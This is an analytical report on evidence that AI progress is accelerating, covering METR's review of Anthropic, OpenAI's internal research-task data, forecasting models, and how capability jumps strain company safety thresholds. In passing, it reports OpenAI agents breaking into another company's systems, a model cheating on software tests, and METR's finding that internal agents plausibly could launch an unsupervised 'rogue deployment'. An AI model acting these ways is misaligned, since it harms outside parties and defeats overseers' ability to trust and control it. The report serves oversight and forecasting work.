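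In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from "not yet 2", and the two read differently only because Anthropic had made a factor of two important in its policy.

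### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a jump could still have come from a larger model. Training compute was already growing quickly, and dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the usual compute trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. If so, Anthropic could have produced a jump by putting more of its compute into one model, without increasing its total compute faster than before.

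METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this number very uncertain. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, then without AI assistance it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks that other causes played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than from AI doing research independently.

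Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling the research work. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. Suppose each supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods instead supplied two thirds of past progress, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

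Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the rate of improvement grows with the square root of each, so quadrupling the work alone only doubles the rate. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. She raises this to about ten times, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

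Cotra's estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees reported. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity is not the same as the company's speed. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. If researchers' work matters twice as much as compute for experiments, a threefold improvement in methods takes about five times as much work instead of nine.

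Thomas Kwa of METR made a separate estimate from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the average researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that only an AI system had checked the mathematics. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would be too little to explain METR's result. Under Cotra's assumptions, it would make methods improve 1.4 times as fast. If methods supplied half of total progress before, total progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast.

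The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This speed-up occurred at OpenAI, and Anthropic had nothing similar until late 2025, when its own scores sped up by about as much. Each company has therefore doubled its rate of improvement once, but the industry as a whole has not doubled its rate twice. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later than at OpenAI.

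OpenAI's data give this view some support. By October 2026, each of its researchers had agents doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, 11 times as much as earlier in the year. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the industry's best models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is only about 1.2 times as fast, even though its researchers also rely heavily on agents.

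This comparison has weaknesses too. The surge in agent use is recent, so its effects might appear only in later models. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). And Anthropic may get more out of its agents than OpenAI does.

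Spending and hiring could also have contributed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much of it is due to AI. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report named hiring as a cause, and both ranked it first or second in importance. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

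The public evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is much stronger than the public evidence for its cause. METR's estimate of 80% deserves some weight because its staff saw data that the critics did not. But the late arrival of reinforcement learning would explain the timing and rough size of the change, and the public part of the report doesn't rule out that explanation.

### OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks

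OpenAI's measurements come from real work its researchers gave to agents, grouped by how long a person would need to do it. The first two rows of the table are figures OpenAI published in November 2026. The last two are rough calculations from those figures, using the type of curve METR uses and treating the two groups of tasks as taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
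| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half as long in March. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% values are much less certain than the 50% values because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% values are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI reported.

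Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 35% when launching training runs, 29% when building environments for training and testing, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

With differences this large, part of the rise could come from a change in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI warns. If the only tasks were monitoring and writing code for running models, and monitoring's share rose from a fifth to a half, average success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might equally give better agents harder tasks, which would hide an improvement.

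OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. OpenAI also recorded more research activity, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that such figures do not establish that science is moving faster.

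### Naam's argument that real work lags the trend

Naam argues, based on data like these, that METR's chart and forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Extrapolating METR's 80% horizons from ECI scores gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Before this comparison, he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

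He attributes this to a selection effect. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score, so they leave out much of the confusion in ordinary work, even in computer science. He also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

One reply is that METR and OpenAI measure different things. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and on METR's own code such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, its 16 minutes would equal 80 minutes to almost five hours on METR's scale. The extrapolated horizon is about nine hours, so the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of roughly two to seven. Naam argues that this difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

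The remaining gap also has plausible causes. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions, while OpenAI's researchers can give agents any task they like and correct them along the way. Agents could therefore have a low success rate on the researchers' tasks and a high one on METR's. Naam accepts that the charts may be right about the benchmark, but he objects to treating it as a measure of how well AI can do research.

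A constant gap between performance on tests and on real work would not affect whether progress is sudden, since both would grow at the same rate, but a widening gap would mean that performance on real work is improving more slowly. On the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, somewhat slower than the almost fourfold growth implied by METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, which makes Naam's case much stronger. High success rates matter most for handing over work without checking it, and OpenAI's figures show little progress at the 80% level since March.

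## How sudden gains would change forecasts

Many forecasts extend METR's trend to estimate when AI agents will be able to do a month's or a year's work. If the time horizon is h₀ today and doubles every T days, it reaches a target H after T · log₂(H / h₀) days. In the table, h₀ is 40 hours, about the length press reports give for GPT-6 Astra, a work month is 167 hours, and a work year is 2,000 hours.

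| | Days to a work month | Days to a work year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 110 days | 227 | 621 |
| Immediate level jump of one doubling, then doubling every 110 days | 117 | 511 |
| Immediate change of speed, to doubling every 55 days | 113 | 310 |
| Immediate slowdown, to doubling every 196 days | 404 | 1,106 |

The level jump brings every later date forward by 110 days. Doubling the speed halves every wait, so the work month comes 113 days sooner and the work year 310 days sooner. If the waits are counted from Astra's release in early September 2026, either change would move the forecast for the work month from April 2027 to late December 2026. The work year would arrive in January 2028 after the level jump, but in July 2027 after a doubling of speed.

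The two paths cross after 110 days, at a time horizon of 160 hours. For the first 220 days they stay within a factor of two of each other, which is METR's usual measurement error. Someone who saw an agent reach a horizon of one work month at New Year could not tell from the horizon alone whether agents would reach one work year in six months or thirteen.

Errors in the starting level matter more than errors in the growth rate for near targets, but less for distant ones. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 110 days, that shifts every forecast date by 132 days. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date for reaching a work-month horizon by 23 days and the date for a work-year horizon by 62 days.

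The choice of tasks can affect a forecast more than any of this. The success rates that OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply a horizon of roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that pace, agents would reach a horizon of one work month 31 months later, around May 2029. A forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks on METR's suite therefore doesn't apply to month-long research projects inside a company.

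### Whether each doubling is easier than the last

Some forecasters expect growth to be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was the lead author of its *AI 2027* scenario. When METR published its first results in 2025, he suggested that each doubling might take about 10% less time than the last.

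Kokotajlo argues that if an AI system could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, it would be hard to name a skill it still lacked for a 160-year task. Yet on an exponential trend, that task is four doublings away. He also thinks that as tasks get longer, each further increase in length requires fewer new skills. Going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires many new skills, but going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks requires few. If AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, the later doublings should come faster.

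If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the last one took, n doublings take T · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) days. Even an infinite number of doublings takes T / (1 − r) days, so the horizon exceeds any given length by a fixed date. The table again starts at 40 hours, and the first doubling takes T = 110 days.

| Time for each doubling | Days to a work month | Days to a work year | Days to 100 work years | Days to an unlimited horizon |
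|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 227 | 621 | 1,352 | never |
| 5% less than the last | 221 | 553 | 1,029 | 2,200 |
| 10% less than the last | 215 | 493 | 799 | 1,100 |
| 20% less than the last | 203 | 394 | 515 | 550 |

The four curves reach a horizon of one work month within 24 days of each other, but they reach 100 work years more than two years apart. Measurements from the next few months could therefore hardly show which curve is right. A forecaster who changes the assumption from 10% to 20% moves the date of an unlimited horizon from 2029 to 2028 without any new data.

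Past growth supports less acceleration than Kokotajlo proposed. Time horizons doubled 9.4 times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Astra (40 hours), over about 1,270 days. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, and the next takes 110 days, those 9.4 doublings would have taken about 1,870 days. A reduction of 4% per doubling fits the actual time, and makes the forecast date for a work-year time horizon less than two months earlier. Even that 4% may reflect a single speed-up when reasoning models arrived, which would give no reason to expect further acceleration.

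METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. In the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so this result doesn't rule out doubling times that shrink more slowly.

One objection is that the horizon could in principle grow at a steady rate forever, because METR defines it by whether an agent succeeds at a task, not whether it does as well as a person. Very long tasks may also be harder than their length suggests. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. METR's method averages the times of successful attempts only, so it would rate the proof as a seven-year task, although hardly anyone could do it in seven years.

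Skills may also improve gradually instead of being present or absent, and examples of long tasks are scarcer in training data. Nguyen and Fithian found no sign that doublings get easier between 30 minutes and about a day, the length of the longest tasks in the suite they studied. Forecasts for the next two years depend on when the curve starts to bend, and Kokotajlo's argument is less persuasive about that than about where the curve must end.

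Cotra gives a reason why the bend might come soon. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among people, but a month-long software project splits into parts fairly well, and people nearly always divide a project of several years. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by delegating to each other. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

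Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggests measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The two have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could soon diverge. If they do, the time horizon measured in one person's time could grow superexponentially while the horizon measured in team time keeps growing at its old rate. METR's rule that a task must not split easily into independent parts limits this effect, but longer tasks that meet the rule are harder to find.

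### Feedback from AI research

Growth could also accelerate because AI speeds up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this feedback with a fixed number of human researchers and computer chips. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks and also produces more research per chip on the tasks it can already do. More output on automated tasks eventually stops helping if people remain the bottleneck on the others. Automating more tasks without greater efficiency leaves fewer chips for each one.

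The range of tasks and efficiency each have a rate of return, which is the number of times they double when the total research done doubles. Progress accelerates if the lower return is above one and slows if it is below one. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

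This gives the forecast a threshold. A return of 1.1 leads to runaway growth and a return of 0.9 to a gradual slowdown, and we can't tell from current data which is right. The model uses METR's trend only in its estimate for the range of tasks, so a faster trend would probably barely raise the 49%. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and a chip shortage could prevent the acceleration.

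### Forecasts that no longer start from the horizon

The AI Futures Project once called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin notes. By August 2026 its forecasters saw "huge weaknesses" in the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would let a company replace its programmers with AI, and that disagreement over superexponential growth leads to vastly different predictions.

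They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, assuming that the speed-up factor minus one doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that quantity is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, which makes programmers three times as fast. This measure is closer than task length to what the forecast is about, but the result still depends on the assumed curve.

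After METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029.

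The methods in the November update give different dates. Extrapolating programmers' estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027. The group also filtered its main model's simulations, keeping only those in which AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. It moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth than those selected on November alone.

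The thezvi post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration shift the dates dramatically. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also called for far more and better concrete evidence. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check much of what changed these forecasts.

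### The case for a slowdown

Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used only a small part of their training compute. Suppose it starts at 1% of the total, and each year the total triples while the compute for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold. Its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. If this expansion caused the fast growth since 2024, the doubling time might return to its long-run value of about 196 days. In the first table, that moves the date for the work year from May 2028 to September 2029.

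The earlier gains would remain after such a slowdown. Two years of doubling every 110 days instead of every 196 would leave the horizon about 7.5 times as long as it would otherwise have been. On a ten-year chart, a temporary speedup therefore looks much like a level jump.

Epoch AI's results fit this explanation, because the acceleration it found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. But the expansion shows little sign so far of running out. Astra was still on the faster trend in September 2026. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

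### Why earlier forecasts missed

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the record time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would still be below about 15 hours in December, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already near that level in February. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR rated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four on every run. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

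The estimate for Opus 4.6 alone could not show this, because growth from Claude Opus 4.5 at the slow long-run rate would have given 6.8 hours by then, which is within METR's wide interval. Cotra explains that she relied too much on the long-run doubling time of 212 days. She would have predicted 43 hours for the end of the year if she had used the 118 days that METR had estimated for models since 2024, and 54 hours if she had used the pace of 2025 alone.

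Astra's result supports her explanation. Projecting forward from Opus 4.5 gives 13 hours at Astra's release with the slow rate and 28 hours with the faster one. The reported figure is about 40 hours. On a logarithmic scale, using the slow rate accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 13 and 40 hours, and the rest is within the usual measurement error, so a jump isn't needed to explain the result.

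After Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. The 110-day trend, extended from Astra's 40 hours, reaches about 85 hours on 31 December, so her new guess is slightly above it.

In late 2025, when the best measured horizon was just under three hours, a METR researcher informally polled about a dozen colleagues on the same question. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the record would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The horizon had to double about every 160 days to reach 16 hours by then, or about every 115 days to reach 32. Astra's reported horizon is longer than 32 hours.

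The staff, like Cotra, gave too little weight to the faster rate, but one outcome with a 29% chance doesn't show that the poll was badly wrong. The staff also anticipated the measurement problem and put the chance that METR would still report a comparable figure at only about 60%, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours. The longer tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues made a figure possible, but whether it is comparable is debatable.

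Forecasts of the 80% horizon missed in the opposite direction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. A reader pointed out that the superexponential line from *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year, and took the gap as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* model. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder, about a ninth of the forecast.

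Four months later, METR's chart showed about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so a forecast that had been too high by a factor of nine now looked roughly four months early. Some of the increase could be a real jump in reliability, but failures on very short tasks and the changes to METR's suite and fit partly explain why the forecast seemed to fail and then recover. One near hit is also weak evidence for superexponential growth, because a faster exponential could have passed through the same point.

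The AI Futures Project's August forecast of how much AI would speed up progress failed within three months. The group later used METR's report to derive a speed-up of 1.7 for November, and even the most aggressive version of its forecast had given less than a 4% chance of one that large. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR considers a total speed-up of 1.3 plausible, and AI's share of that would be smaller still, so these forecasts may have been less wrong about the rate than they seem. The forecasters may have revised their dates by more than the evidence justified.

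### Putting jumps into a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of change is coming can assign a probability to each. Suppose, for illustration, that the four trends in the first table have probabilities of 50% for steady growth, 15% for the level jump, 15% for the doubling of speed and 20% for the slowdown. Suppose also that the measured horizon has a standard error of one doubling around each trend. The table below gives the probability that the measured horizon will exceed each target after one year.

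| | More than a work month | More than a work year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend only | 90% | 1% |
| Mixture of the four trends | 83% | 14% |

The mixture makes the work month slightly less likely, because growth might slow, but makes the work year 14 times as likely. Nearly all of the added probability comes from the possibility that growth doubles in speed. Widening the error around a single trend could also give the work year a 14% chance, but it would not help the forecaster decide what evidence to look for.

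The mixture also limits how far one new record should change a forecast. Suppose a model's measured time horizon is 160 hours after 110 days, twice the 80 hours expected from steady growth. By Bayes' rule, the probability of steady growth falls only from 50% to 45%. The probabilities of a level jump and a doubling of speed each rise from 15% to 22%, because 160 hours is the expected value under both. A reading 110 days later would begin to separate them, since the expected value would be 320 hours after a level jump and 640 after a doubling of speed.

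Forecasters should allow for large errors in time horizons near the task suite's ceiling, especially on the high side. The interval around an ordinary test score narrows as the score approaches 100%, while the interval around a time horizon widens near the ceiling, which Cotra considers an advantage. Forecasters should treat METR's "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview as a lower bound when fitting a trend. Treating it as exactly 16 hours would bias the estimated growth downwards and could make the next well-measured model look like a jump.

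A forecasting question needs fixed test conditions. One example is whether any model will reach a time horizon of one work month in 2026. According to the figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol reached that mark in June if cheating counts as success, but not otherwise.

A usable forecasting question specifies the task suite version, the success rate, the scaffold, the token budget, how cheating is treated, and whether unreleased models count. It also needs a rule for what happens if METR replaces the suite, such as adjusting the target by the average change in the time horizons of older models tested on both versions.

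## How sudden gains would change oversight

Missing a jump in capabilities is more serious for a developer than for a forecaster, who can correct the forecast when the next result arrives. The developer may already be running a dangerous model without adequate protection. To avoid this, AI companies have written safety policies around capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. The company tests its models for these abilities and strengthens its safeguards once a model has one. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* gives an example from March 2025. If Anthropic found that a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical and biological weapons, it would add security protections before releasing that model.

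Such a policy works only if the safeguards are ready in time. That depends on how often the company tests, how much models improve between tests, and how long the safeguards take to build.

### How much can change between two tests

Suppose a model falls just short of a threshold, and the company tests again I days later. If the time horizon doubles every T days, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(I/T) by then. With a doubling time of 110 days and six months between tests, the factor is 3.1. A level jump multiplies this factor by the size of the jump. The table shows how much growth a company must allow for between two tests.

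| Time between tests | Doubling every 110 days | The same, plus a threefold level jump | Doubling every 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.1 times | 9.4 times | 9.9 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 3.6 times | 1.5 times |

When models are tested every six months, a sudden threefold jump in capability is about as dangerous as a doubling of the growth rate. Monthly testing removes most of the danger from faster growth, but the safety margin for a jump still can't be less than threefold, because the whole jump may occur between one model and the next.

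Safeguards also take time to build, and models keep improving meanwhile. If the safeguards take L days and the largest plausible jump is a factor of J, the company has to start work when models are still below the dangerous level by a factor of

M = J · 2^((I + L) / T)

Suppose a danger begins at a time horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, and a company tests its models every six months and needs 90 days to prepare safeguards. Under steady growth, M is 5.6 and the company should start preparing at 30 hours. To allow for a threefold jump as well, it should start at 10 hours, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026. If the jump never comes, the company will have started about 174 days earlier than necessary. Real thresholds concern abilities such as hacking, which nobody measures precisely in hours, so a company would have to estimate M much more roughly.

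If the company stops developing and using stronger models until the safeguards are ready, the lead time L drops out of the formula. A promise to pause can therefore replace a large safety margin.

### Safety margins in the companies' policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for testing models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. To leave a safety margin, Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while it was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

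Dividing six by four left a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute for finishing the tests and installing safeguards. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that increase would take about 64 days. If it grew a hundredfold, tests would come twice as often, but only 32 days would remain. The rule protected less well against an ability that appears abruptly, because a sixfold margin in compute is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities can change within it. On the Word in Context test, the gap in compute between the model that failed and the one that succeeded was about eightfold.

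Anthropic later lengthened the three-month interval to six. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Otherwise, the company had to install the stronger safeguards and, in parallel, test the model again to confirm that it did not need even stronger ones.

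In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy tied each capability level to safeguards Anthropic had to have in place, and included a commitment to pause. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists thresholds alongside the measures Anthropic plans for itself and those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Without a firm promise to pause, there is no guarantee that development will wait while safeguards are prepared, so their full lead time matters.

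The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests that should alert the company before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model that has reached such a level. For some AI research abilities, it also reviews them before large-scale internal use.

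### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

On 5 February 2026, in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber capability for the first time. It did so as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

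The two classifications are 208 days apart. If cyber ability grew as fast as METR's time horizon, it rose 3.7-fold in that time. Steady growth could explain the whole difference between the classifications, so the short interval isn't evidence of a jump. The dates are also when OpenAI made its decisions, so they don't show exactly when the abilities appeared. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been somewhat below the High level, and Astra must have had its abilities before OpenAI finished assessing them.

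Growth between tests could exceed the 3.7-fold distance between the High and Critical levels. With tests every six months, steady growth alone would be 3.1-fold between tests. A twofold jump on top would bring the total to 6.3-fold, enough to take models from just below High to well beyond Critical between one test and the next.

That would have removed much of the warning OpenAI had. After the High classification, it had seven months to build and test deployment safeguards before it needed stricter ones. The formal warning for the Critical level was much shorter, at 25 days, and Astra already existed when it came. The rules for Critical models cover development, so a company that learns a model is Critical only by testing the finished version has missed part of the period when the safeguards should have applied.

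### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's threshold for AI research can also depend on how fast its models are improving. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic could observe or expect two years of normal progress in one year, for reasons that plausibly include substantial automation of its research. In the second case, the faster trend must also seem likely to accelerate further if it continues.

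A one-time jump in capability can suddenly put a model past a cyber threshold, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's threshold for the speed of progress if growth then returns to its old rate. A lasting increase in the growth rate can meet that threshold before any single model looks exceptional.

METR had criticized Anthropic's assessment of this risk before the November dispute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

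Anthropic estimated in August and September that the acceleration was below a factor of two, too low to meet the threshold. In August the company was also fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, though it considered AI a key factor in the faster trends since then. METR thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but added that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not, Zinner reports.

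After METR published its findings on 5 November, Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She reduced the policy to two conditions, a doubling of progress and a plausible link to AI, and thought METR's estimates met both.

Her case is stronger on the second condition than on the first. The second requires only that a large contribution from AI be plausible, and METR's best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. But the first requires a doubling of the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had made without much help from AI. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and it suspected that Anthropic's growth in that period had been unusually slow. Twice the rate of that period could therefore be less than twice the company's best earlier rate.

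Ord also disputed the doubling. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for a one-off gain from the larger training run behind Claude Mythos. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the published test scores. Rodriguez adds that Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Ord's objection is a reasonable reading of the public graph. Shlegeris's reply may be correct too, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see.

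Anthropic's position changed within days. On 2 November it told investors, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 5 November its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR that he had reached many of the same conclusions, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to ETV Bharat, he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, in another amendment to the filing, it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met.

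Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It thus reached Cotra's conclusion by different reasoning. The system card doesn't contradict the decision, because the card concerns a single model, while the decision concerns the direction of the company's research.

There is good reason to count expectations as well as scores, because it takes about half a year to distinguish a lasting doubling of speed from a one-off jump as large as the one at Mythos Preview from scores alone. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November amendment that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

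However, a decision based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic has not said in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

It also said that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy already contains plans for this stage, according to Zinner. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The important question for oversight is how much of this was working on 10 November, because identifying a threshold early helps only if the company uses the extra time to get its safeguards ready.

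### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually get a model late. Amodei said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, it about doubles in those four months, so even perfect tests at release would not show what the most capable models can do by then. An evaluator with access to internal models can see a jump in capability before the public does.

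METR has shown that such access is feasible. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. Tests of only the released models could not have covered how the companies used their agents internally.

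An evaluator with access to a company's models can still be slow to report on them. METR's public review of Anthropic's mid-July models appeared 113 days after the date it covered, slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double. For a permanent evaluator, the useful measure is how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it, and that may happen long before anything is ready to publish.

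Redaction interferes more with checking warnings than with issuing them. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, even though Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the removed evidence and supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let an authority outside the company check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

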